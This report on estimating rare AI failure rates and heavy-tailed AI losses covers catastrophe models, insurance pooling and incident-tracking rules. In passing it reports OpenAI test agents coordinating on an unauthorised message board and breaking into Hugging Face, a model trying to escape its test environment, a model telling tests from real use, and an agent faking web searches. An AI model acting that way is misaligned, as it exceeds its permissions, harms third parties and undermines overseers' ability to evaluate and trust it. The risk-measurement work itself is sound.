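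*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) directly checked how well altered copies reproduce a model's rare responses. It drew a billion short responses from a small model, enough to establish how often the model swore or mentioned goblins, for example, and what those responses looked like. It then tested whether various methods, including Angell's, could produce the same kinds of response with less compute. No method both used little compute and stayed faithful to the original. On one task, a copy altered through its internal activity produced gibberish containing a swear word, whereas the original swore in more or less normal sentences. Blending the copies with the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, made them more faithful, and more faithful copies gave more accurate probabilities.

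In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not from altered copies, and devote more of the effort to continuing partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. This avoids the mismatch between the original and a copy, but it can still miss failures that give no early sign.

An estimate of exactly zero is an especially misleading error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that methods that search for failure-causing inputs often find none and return zero for events that do happen. They also found that the best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, and that a method that tended to overestimate did better when the penalty was heavy.

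### Whether real use resembles the test

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the queries tested. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to bypass the safeguards. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, the estimated chance for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Failures can also cluster in a few inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the same fraction, 2/7. The researchers used such clusters to measure failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs. But clustering means that a modest change in what people ask can greatly change the failure rate.

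Testers can sample from the queries that people really send. Angell and colleagues estimated risks for 30% of their reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and probably included rewordings of the same requests.

Williams and colleagues tested how well misbehaviour rates estimated before a model's release predicted the rates after it. They took people's conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five, which is good for events that often occur fewer than 50 times in 100,000 replies. The worst prediction, for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was too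 low by a factor of 21. Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is the best evidence that testers can predict failure rates before release, but it covers fairly common failures and small changes between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, though the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between models, so even recent conversations can be a poor guide to future rates.

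Neither method accounts for users learning from each other. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer, so sending it once adds 0.017 expected failures. If the user who wrote it posts it online and others send it 10,000 times, it adds about 170. Jones and colleagues say they do not model attackers who adapt or other changes in use. Assuming that use stays the same is more reasonable for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse.

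The model may also behave differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This does not prove that the model behaves better in tests, but if it does, running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem. In replays, signs that the model suspected a test were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use.

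AI agents, which act on computer systems as well as answer questions, are harder to test because the tests can do damage. Xun and colleagues mention that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Williams and colleagues have another model imitate the responses of outside systems, so that the agent being tested doesn't act on the real ones. When the imitating model had the original code and records of past responses, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real system 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. But a simulation based on past responses may not show what happens when a more capable model tries something new.

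### From failure rates to harm

All of these methods measure how often failures happen, not how much harm they cause. Angell and colleagues use a judge that grades answers on a five-point scale, but they convert the grades to yes or no before estimating anything. So an answer that barely passes the cutoff counts as much as one that gives a capable attacker the last missing step.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model's output exceeds each of a series of rising severity levels. They keep the most severe results from one round of queries, search near them for worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of the successive steps. For example, if one query in ten reaches the next level at each step, four steps give a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs no access to the model's internals.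 So far they have applied it only to answers that are far too long or repetitive, where severity means wasted computing power. They also caution that the probabilities depend on the artificial prompts they generate and do not estimate how often these failures occur in real use.

Estimating the deaths or dollar losses from a harmful answer requires further assumptions about who receives it, what they can do with it and what else might stop them. Catastrophe scenarios are meant to supply these. Without those assumptions, even a large fall in the failure rate is hard to interpret. If the harm from each failure follows the Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the worst 1% of failures cause 66% of the harm. A developer who eliminates 90% of failures but none of that worst 1% would then reduce the expected harm by at most about a third.

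## Building catastrophe scenarios

When a hazard is new or changing, insurers estimate losses by modeling their causes. A hurricane model, for example, combines the hazard (how often storms of each strength arrive), the exposure (which buildings are in their path), the vulnerability (how much damage a given wind does to each building) and the resulting loss. Each part can draw on different evidence, so the insurer doesn't need a long record of total losses. Nuclear engineers took a similar approach in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineers broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

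Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that AI insurance needs catastrophe models. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a model fitted to past claims soon goes out of date. By their estimates, incidents have grown more slowly than use, but the largest losses seem to be rising. They also say that by the 1970s insurers priced nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data. But nuclear losses are so heavy-tailed that a few decades of claims are weak evidence that those prices were right.

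### A fault in a widely used model

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms against errors by their AI agents, and 3,000 of them use the same underlying model. An update to that model introduces a fault that makes agents approve payments they should refuse. The inputs below are made up for illustration.

| Part | Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Chance of a serious fault | 5% a year |
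| Exposure | Insured firms using the model | 3,000 |
| Vulnerability | Share of those firms that lose money | 2% (60% chance), 10% (30%) or 50% (10%) |
| Loss | Average loss per affected firm | $100,000 (60% chance), $500,000 (30%) or $5 million (10%) |

For each simulated year, a computer draws at random whether a fault occurs. If one does, it draws a share of firms and an average loss, and multiplies them. A 10% share and an average loss of $500,000, for example, give 300 × $500,000, or $150 million. After many thousands of simulated years, the fraction of years with losses at or above each level settles at these values:

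| Loss | Yearly chance of at least this loss, share and average loss independent | The same, if they rise together |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 5% | 5% |
| $30 million | 3.2% | 2% |
| $150 million | 1.4% | 2% |
| $300 million | 0.65% | 0.5% |
| $750 million | 0.35% | 0.5% |
| $1.5 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| $7.5 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the two draws are independent, the expected loss is $9.8 million a year, and 38% of it comes from the 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $7.5 billion. But a fault that nobody notices for weeks would probably hit more firms and cost each of them more. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the largest share always comes with the largest average loss. The 100-year return level is $150 million in both cases, but the 250-year return level rises from $300 million to $7.5 billion, and the expected loss quadruples to $40 million a year.

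Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling how inputs depend on each other takes a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related.

### One cause, many claims

In this scenario, an average of about 14 firms a year lose money. If the 3,000 firms had unrelated failures at the same average rate, the number would almost never reach 30 in a year. With a shared fault, it is zero in 19 years out of 20, and in the remaining year it is at least 60 and possibly 1,500. When one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once, insurers call it accumulation.

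Trout and colleagues report that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, but they also say that nobody tracks this share systematically, so the figure is rough. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use. Some events could affect customers of every provider, such as a court ruling that makes firms liable for their agents' mistakes, or an attack that works on all models.

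Provider concentration overstates the risk somewhat, because each provider offers several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps most when a model stops working, and less in the scenario above, where the agents keep running and nobody has yet noticed that their decisions are wrong.

Selling more policies does not reduce this kind of risk. If the insurer doubles the number of customers who use the faulty model, every loss in the table doubles. Spreading the 3,000 firms equally across three models with independent faults would leave the expected loss unchanged but cut the worst loss from any one fault to $2.5 billion.

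### When pooling stops helping

Even without a common cause, pooling can fail if the losses are heavy-tailed enough. Suppose n firms have independent Pareto losses with minimum m, and each pays an equal share of the total. For that share to exceed a high level x, the total has to exceed nx, which usually takes one enormous loss. Each firm has a chance of (m/(nx))^α of a loss that large, so the chance that at least one does is about

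n · (m/(nx))^α = n^(1−α) · (m/x)^α

A firm on its own exceeds x with probability (m/x)^α. Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of a very large bill by about n^(1−α). For 100 firms:

| α | Effect of pooling on each firm's chance of a very large bill |
|---|---|
| 2 | Falls to about 1% of its former value |
| 1.5 | Falls to about 10% |
| 1.1 | Falls to about 63% |
| 1 | Hardly changes |
| 0.65 | Rises about fivefold |

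The last row uses an exponent in the middle of the published range for cyber losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that when α is 1 or less, pooling raises the chance of exceeding every level above the minimum loss, not only very high ones. With two firms and α = 0.5, a firm alone has a 10% chance of a bill above 100 times the minimum, and a firm that shares has a 14% chance. Members of a pool pay more often but less each time, and for losses this heavy-tailed the higher frequency matters more. This cannot happen when the mean is finite, because pooling leaves each member's mean bill unchanged, and a bill more likely to exceed every level would have a higher mean.

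Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this result. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) concludes that anyone who prefers smaller losses should hold a single risk rather than pool several. Chen and colleagues add the caveat that both options are infinitely bad for risk-averse people who compare expected utilities. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) argues that the result reflects a changed idea of risk, because departing from an infinite mean loss is desirable. An insurer with a fixed reserve per policy is still more likely to run out of money if it pools such losses.

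Real policies have limits, which for AI are now in the tens of millions of dollars. A limit gives every claim a finite mean, so pooling independent claims works again, but losses above the limit stay with the firms or the people they harm. Limits do little about accumulation. If each of the 1,500 affected firms in the scenario lost $5 million, a $10 million limit would not reduce the worst loss.

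### Borrowing a loss distribution

Modellers still need numbers for the parts of a scenario that have no history. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process without AI and adding a small chance ε of an extreme failure:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) · F_similar(t) + ε · F_extreme(t)

F(t) is the probability that the outcome is at most t. The extreme part of the distribution has a heavy tail. As data arrive, the analyst re-estimates the parameters and tests whether the borrowed distribution shape still fits.

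Perrier's example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking takes people an average of 10 time units. An AI system averages 8, apart from a 2% chance of an extreme delay. Perrier simulates the business in two ways. One correlates the outcomes of the three stages directly, and the other lets the system move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

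| Simulation | Use of AI | Mean cost or time | Level exceeded in 5% of runs | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated stages | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| | All stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Failure states | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| | All stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the first simulation, AI improves the mean and the 5% level but makes the worst runs worse. In the second, AI makes all three worse, so whether AI improves or worsens the mean depends on how the modeller connects the stages.

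The assumed tail matters just as much. Suppose an extreme picking delay lasts at least 50 time units and follows a Pareto distribution. At a 2% failure rate, the AI system's overall average is 9.3 if α = 3, 10.8 if α = 1.5 and 18.8 if α = 1.1. The AI is faster than people on average only in the first case. Collecting 30 extreme failures, enough for a rough estimate of α, would take about 1,500 runs, which is feasible in a warehouse but not for rare disasters.

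### Models of cyber and biological misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to model AI misuse scenarios. It covers nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it estimates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of completing each step of the attack.

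The team estimated the risk without AI from threat reports, law enforcement data and case studies, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model. To add the effect of AI, they asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Nine experts gave these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Because that scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other scenarios, prompting it to answer as five different experts. A human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

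In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' did. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. That AI predates Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

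These models handle extremes less well. For each quantity, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution with a lowest and a highest possible value, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest damage is near zero and the most likely is $1 million, the mean is $2.3 million when the highest is $10 million and $17 million when the highest is $100 million. The expected damage therefore depends heavily on a maximum inferred from each expert's stated range. AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Lowering the upper end of a skewed range lowers its mean even if attacks are no less dangerous.

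Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. An earlier pilot with eleven experts, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered only whether a criminal group could develop and deploy malware. It found that models of the time might raise the group's chance of success by 5–10 percentage points.

Models of biological misuse have weaker inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the average casualties, but gives no values for attacks or casualties. It notes that AI help with information may not raise the chance of success much if the physical steps remain very difficult. If the information stage succeeds 20% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.2%. Raising the first figure to 80% raises the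 overall chance to only 0.8%, but quadruples the expected casualties.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) predicts the chance of success for each step in an AI's instructions from the 20 most similar examples in its data, multiplies these chances and weights the result by casualties from past biological weapons. For the yearly number of attempts, it uses the 30 mass murders recorded in 2017. This is a poor substitute for a count of biological attacks, because mass murderers rarely try to make pathogens. The average of past casualties is also unreliable because the record is short. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses verbal ratings instead of numbers. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and their success rate, but rates greater severity as only a "realistic possibility".

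### Assumptions open to challenge

Critics can fairly object that a scenario model only repeats its author's assumptions in numerical form. The 250-year loss of $7.5 billion in the worked example follows from the inputs and the choice to let them rise together, and more simulations would not make it more credible. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate models of AI catastrophes against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. They also warn that many models may give only a lower bound on risk, since each covers a limited set of scenarios.

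Modellers reply that people rely on assumptions anyway, and that writing them down lets others find mistakes. In Perrier's example, the errors in the AI's demand forecasts that are meant to be extreme average 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the extreme errors are usually smaller than the ordinary ones. Any reader can find and correct this mistake because Perrier published the inputs. A claim that AI forecasting had a dangerous tail, with no numbers attached, would have been much harder to check.

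This reply is strongest where someone can measure the disputed input. Insurers could find out how many customers use each provider, and developers could test how quickly they detect a faulty update. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of the worst fault this way, but a modeller can vary it and see whether the decision changes. In the worked example, doubling the chance of a fault doubles the expected loss, while doubling both the share of firms and the average loss quadruples it. An insurer would therefore learn more from studying how faults spread than from refining the 5% estimate.

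Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguards highest, which could be enough to decide where to spend money. Agreement between models is less reassuring when they share an assumption. If both treat the number of affected firms and the loss per firm as independent, both could estimate the 250-year loss at $300 million and be wrong by a factor of 25.

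## What the incident record shows about the largest harms

There appears to be no published estimate of a tail exponent for the deaths or dollar losses from AI incidents, so whether harm from AI is heavy-tailed is an open question. Scenario modellers cannot yet check their assumptions about the largest losses against a record of past incidents. The evidence so far comes from the ways AI systems fail, ratings of severity and the tails of related quantities.

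### Reasons to expect a heavy tail

Many firms run the same few models, so a single fault can hurt anywhere from one firm to thousands. Human staff also make mistakes, but Trout and colleagues point out that no single update changes how all employees think. They compare a fault in a shared model to the outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, which had an estimated cost to the United States in the tens of billions of dollars.

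Failures can also spread. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes University of Toronto research showing that publicly available AI models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. This kind of harm multiplies, as in an epidemic. One infected device becomes about 3,300 in 20 days if the number grows by 50% a day, and more than a million if it doubles every day.

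A sudden change in an AI system's behaviour could have a similar effect. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system that stays safe until some quantity, such as its computing power or the strength of an attack on it, passes a critical value. Let d be the distance past that value. The loss is zero when d is negative, and otherwise it follows a power of d. If the loss Y equals d^k, with k positive, then

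P(Y > y) = P(d > y^(1/k))

so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of d. If d has a Pareto tail with exponent a, the loss has a Pareto tail with exponent a/k. But if d has a thin tail, such as P(d > s) = e^(−s), the chance of a large loss is e^(−y^(1/k)), which eventually falls faster than any Pareto. In this version the critical point does not create a heavy tail, and can only pass on or reshape one that already exists.

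The jump creates a heavy tail by itself only if the loss is unlimited at the critical value and shrinks with distance beyond it. If Y = d^(−k), where d is that distance, a loss above y requires d to be between 0 and y^(−1/k). The probability of this is roughly proportional to y^(−1/k), which gives a Pareto tail with α = 1/k. This seems an odd description of AI risk, because a system just past the critical value would do more harm than one far past it. Perrier's proof contradicts itself by using both this version and one in which larger losses require a greater distance. The paper presents a theoretical model without incident data, so it shows how a heavy tail could arise but not that one has.

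### Reasons for doubt

Most recorded incidents are minor. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the severity ratings of 1,498 incidents in MIT's tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5, the highest rating.

This is weaker evidence against a heavy tail than it looks, because heavy-tailed losses are mostly small too. The ratings also give only an order of severity. Suppose each level stands for losses a fixed number of times larger than the level below, and that losses follow a Pareto distribution from level 1 upwards. With ten incidents out of 1,498 at level 5, the implied exponent depends almost entirely on the size of the steps:

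| Each level's losses compared with the level below | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 1.8 |
| 3 times as large | 1.1 |
| 10 times as large | 0.54 |

The same ratings are compatible with a fairly mild tail and with an infinite mean.

Giudici and colleagues also calculate how concentrated the ratings are. Environmental harm has the highest score on their main index, 0.461. MIT rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, and the score would be almost the same, about 0.462, if every incident had the same rating on all three. Nearly all the ratings for environmental harm are low, so its high score means that almost nothing serious is on record, not that a few incidents did most of the damage. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high score does not by itself indicate greater severity.

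*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) studies errors by 21 language models rather than incidents. It grades the severity of the errors and finds that a pure Pareto distribution is not the best fit for any model. A stretched exponential fits best for 13 models, a Pareto with a cut-off for four and an ordinary exponential for four. However, the severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so it cannot show how severe the worst errors might be. The severity of an error is also not the same as the harm it causes.

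People may be able to contain failures before they become disasters. Mills (2026) reports in Axios that some at OpenAI regard the July attack on Hugging Face as a one-off, because the test was unusual and controls have since improved. Other executives and researchers have little confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. Containment makes the tail lighter only if it works better against large failures than small ones. A safeguard that stops 90% of failures regardless of size makes losses at every level one-tenth as frequent but leaves the tail exponent α unchanged.

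Harm also has limits, since a firm can lose only so much, but a few events can still dominate the total. With α = 1.1, capping losses at a million times the smallest loss reduces the largest 1% of events' share of total losses only from 66% to about 56%.

### Tails of related quantities

The nearest published fit is for cyberattacks in general. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) measures cyber events by a weighted count of victims and finds an α of 0.74 when converted to this report's notation. Events ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold band of sizes contains about 1.8 times as many victims as the band below. The data are compatible with a Pareto tail (p = 0.52), but other curves may also fit. If most of the harm from AI comes through cyberattacks, it may have a similar tail. But dollar losses may not follow the same tail as victim counts,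 and AI could change how attacks spread and how quickly defenders stop them.

A second fit uses AI incidents, but it measures news coverage. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident. The exponent was 2.53, which corresponds to an α of 1.53 if it describes the probability density, as such exponents usually do. The most heavily covered incident had 151 reports, less than 0.1% of the total. The fit is little help in estimating losses, because a shocking failure that costs nothing can attract far more coverage than an expensive one that a company settles privately.

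Modellers who need a tail for AI losses must therefore assume one. For the mixture model of ordinary and extreme failures, for example, Perrier suggests that experts choose the chance of an extreme failure and the heaviness of its tail, then revise both as data arrive.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines the number of users, the number of messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. Both indexes start at 1 in 2023.

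By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. There are only three yearly data points, and the incident index counts both real harm and attempts that companies stopped. Better detection also raises the number of banned accounts even if misuse stays the same. Trout and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation actions per message on its products fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025.

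The index also doesn't measure the size of losses. Trout and colleagues base their claim that the worst losses seem to be rising on individual cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

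The largest loss would probably have grown even if AI had become no more dangerous, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. With α = 1.1, 3.8 times as many incidents raise the expected largest loss by a factor of about 3.3. The difference between a refund and tens of millions is far greater. But a few well-known cases are not a representative sample, and the amount in a lawsuit is what the plaintiff alleges. Trout and colleagues say only that the distribution of losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the largest risks.

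Even if both trends are real, we can't tell from them whether AI is becoming safer per use. Incidents per use could fall by 80% and expected harm per use would still rise if the average loss per incident grew more than fivefold. When losses are heavy-tailed, a few years of data are not enough to tell whether the average has grown that much.

### One incident or 700

Anyone who adds up AI harm first has to decide what counts as one incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board during the July test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A tracker could record the attack as one incident, because the agents worked together against one company, or as 700, because each agent ran in a separate test environment.

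In a year with 300 other incidents, counting the attack as one incident gives a total of 301, while counting it as 700 gives 1,000. If, for illustration, the attack cost $7 million, the record would contain either one loss of $7 million or 700 losses of $10,000 each. Total harm is the same, but splitting the attack removes a large loss from the data used to estimate the tail.

For that purpose, it is better to count the attack as one incident. The 700 agents shared a cause, and the standard methods for estimating tails assume independent losses. Insurers face a similar decision when they apply a policy limit to a group of related claims, and Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies specify what makes several losses a single event. The number of agents is still worth recording, because a developer may want to know how readily agents join an attack that others have started.

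People who build automated databases make the same choice when they set rules for merging reports. Zhang and colleagues add a report to an incident only if it matches every report already there. When they tried a looser rule that merged any chain of matching reports, more than 260,000 of their reports ended up in a single "incident". The strict rule can instead split one incident into several. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476.

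In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than the roughly 1,700 that the AI Incident Database had recorded in its whole history. The two counts cover different things, because the companies' cases include internal tests and failed attempts, and most have caused no known harm.

Such a count also depends on how much testing a company does. Mills notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test designed to make the task impossible without escaping. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce 150 incidents and a million would produce 15,000. A company that tested more would seem more dangerous unless it also published the number of runs.

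### Losses with several causes

A single decision about cause can change a year's total by billions of dollars. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, said that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

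If a tracker counts every loss in which AI played some part, the total includes the whole $6.3 billion, equal to about 30% of the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI recorded in 2025. If it counts only losses that would not have happened without AI, the amount depends on whether the hackers could have found another way in, which outsiders can hardly judge. A tracker could also attribute a share of the loss to AI, but there is no agreed method for choosing between, say, 10% and 50%, a difference of $2.5 billion.

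The OECD's AI monitor faced a similar decision about a global outage and classified it as an AI incident, although the company denied that AI had caused it. The reasoning, written by a language model, was partly that the outage affected an AI system. By that standard, a power cut that stopped a chatbot could count as an AI incident.

Whether a broad or a narrow rule is better depends on the purpose. An insurer that covers AI tools wants to know about the Binance theft, since a hijacked tool could lead to a claim. Someone estimating what AI adds to cybercrime needs to know how much would have been lost in the theft without AI. The practical solution is to record AI's role separately from the loss, for example as the attacker's tool, the weak point or the system that acted by itself, and to publish totals with and without disputed cases.

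### Incidents that nobody reports

Many incidents never enter a public record. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief, notes that the public learned about recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies they breached and government testers. Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is a larger problem for the AI Incident Database than exaggeration from media attention. They add that businesses have a reputational reason to keep their AI failures quiet.

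If the unreported incidents were a random sample, they would lower the total but leave the shape of the tail unchanged. In practice, the chance of a report probably depends on the size of the loss. Suppose that chance is proportional to x^g for a loss of size x. Then

recorded α = true α − g

Suppose the true exponent is 1.5 and a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to become public. Then g is 0.3 and the recorded exponent is 1.2. The expected harm from losses above a given level equals that level times the chance of exceeding it, times a multiplier that depends on the exponent. The true multiplier is 3, but the multiplier calculated from the record would be 6. If companies are instead better at hiding large losses, so that the chance of a loss becoming public halves with each tenfold increase in size, the recorded exponent is 1.8 and the calculated multiplier is 2.25.

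News-based databases probably have the first problem, because journalists favour serious cases. Voluntary reports from companies could easily have the second. The formula must stop holding once nearly every loss becomes public, so the distortion should be smallest for disasters that nobody could hide.

### What a tracker should publish

These problems require a summary other than a yearly count. Suppose 200 AI incidents occur in one year. Of these, 150 cost $10,000 each, 40 cost $100,000 each, eight cost $1 million each, one costs $20 million and one costs $500 million. The largest is a faulty update that costs 500 firms $1 million each, and experts disagree about whether AI caused it.

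| | Fault counted once | Counted 500 times | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 699 | 199 |
| Total loss | $533.5 million | $533.5 million | $33.5 million |
| Average loss | $2.7 million | $760,000 | $170,000 |
| Median loss | $10,000 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Incidents costing at least $1 million | 10 | 509 | 9 |
| At least $10 million | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At least $100 million | 1 | 0 | 0 |
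| Largest loss | $500 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Largest loss as a share of the total | 94% | 4% | 60% |

A conventional report of 200 incidents with an average cost of $2.7 million would be accurate but misleading, since 198 of them cost $1 million or less. Adding the median and the largest loss would show that the typical incident cost little and that one fault caused nearly all the damage. The other two columns show why a tracker has to state its rules on units and causes. Even the median, which is usually stable, rises a hundredfold when the tracker counts one fault as 500 incidents.

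Counts of incidents above a fixed level are useful because they stay comparable when reporters start covering more minor cases. MIT's tracker already lets users select incidents above a chosen severity rating, but levels in dollars and deaths would be better for estimating a tail. Abraham and colleagues suggest using established injury scales such as KABCO, which US police use for road crashes, and checking severity against official crash reports.

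But these counts are small, so a tracker should also publish counts that cover several years. If incidents of at least $10 million happen once a year on average, there is a 26% chance of two or more in a given year even when the average has not changed. Engineers who study power cuts have a similar problem. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) uses only events above a fixed size and takes the logarithm of the number of outages in each, which makes the measure less erratic. The result describes how heavy the tail is, but a tracker would still need to publish the losses themselves so that readers can work out the total.

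Incident counts should appear alongside exposure, which is the amount of use or, for incidents in tests, the number of runs. Suppose the previous year had 150 incidents, half as much use and a total loss of $30 million. Incidents per unit of use have then fallen by a third, while the total loss has risen almost eighteenfold. Reporting only one of these changes would give a false impression.

Near misses need their own category. They are more common than disasters, so they provide information sooner, but adding them to the main count would make a company that looks hard for problems appear worse than one that does not. They also differ from what the OECD calls hazards, which in one case included a general warning about AI-enabled attacks on banks, from an article that described no specific attack. A near miss should be an event that happened, and its record should note what prevented the harm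 and how much harm the event could have done.

A tracker should also keep its earlier figures when it revises them. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database still updates its counts for past years. Losses can change even more than counts, because large lawsuits take years to settle. If the first estimate of the $500 million fault had been $50 million, the year's total would have started at $83.5 million. With the earlier figures, readers can see how much past totals grew after publication and judge how far to trust the latest one.

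Much of this information would have to come from companies and their insurers. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of insurance claims, compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous system for other reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anaesthesia offers a precedent for pooling claims. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims so that doctors could study what had gone wrong. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. Better monitoring and training may explain much of the improvement, but nobody could have measured it without pooled records of severity.

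### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe narrower rules that may apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the test exposes no data and harms no investor or customer.

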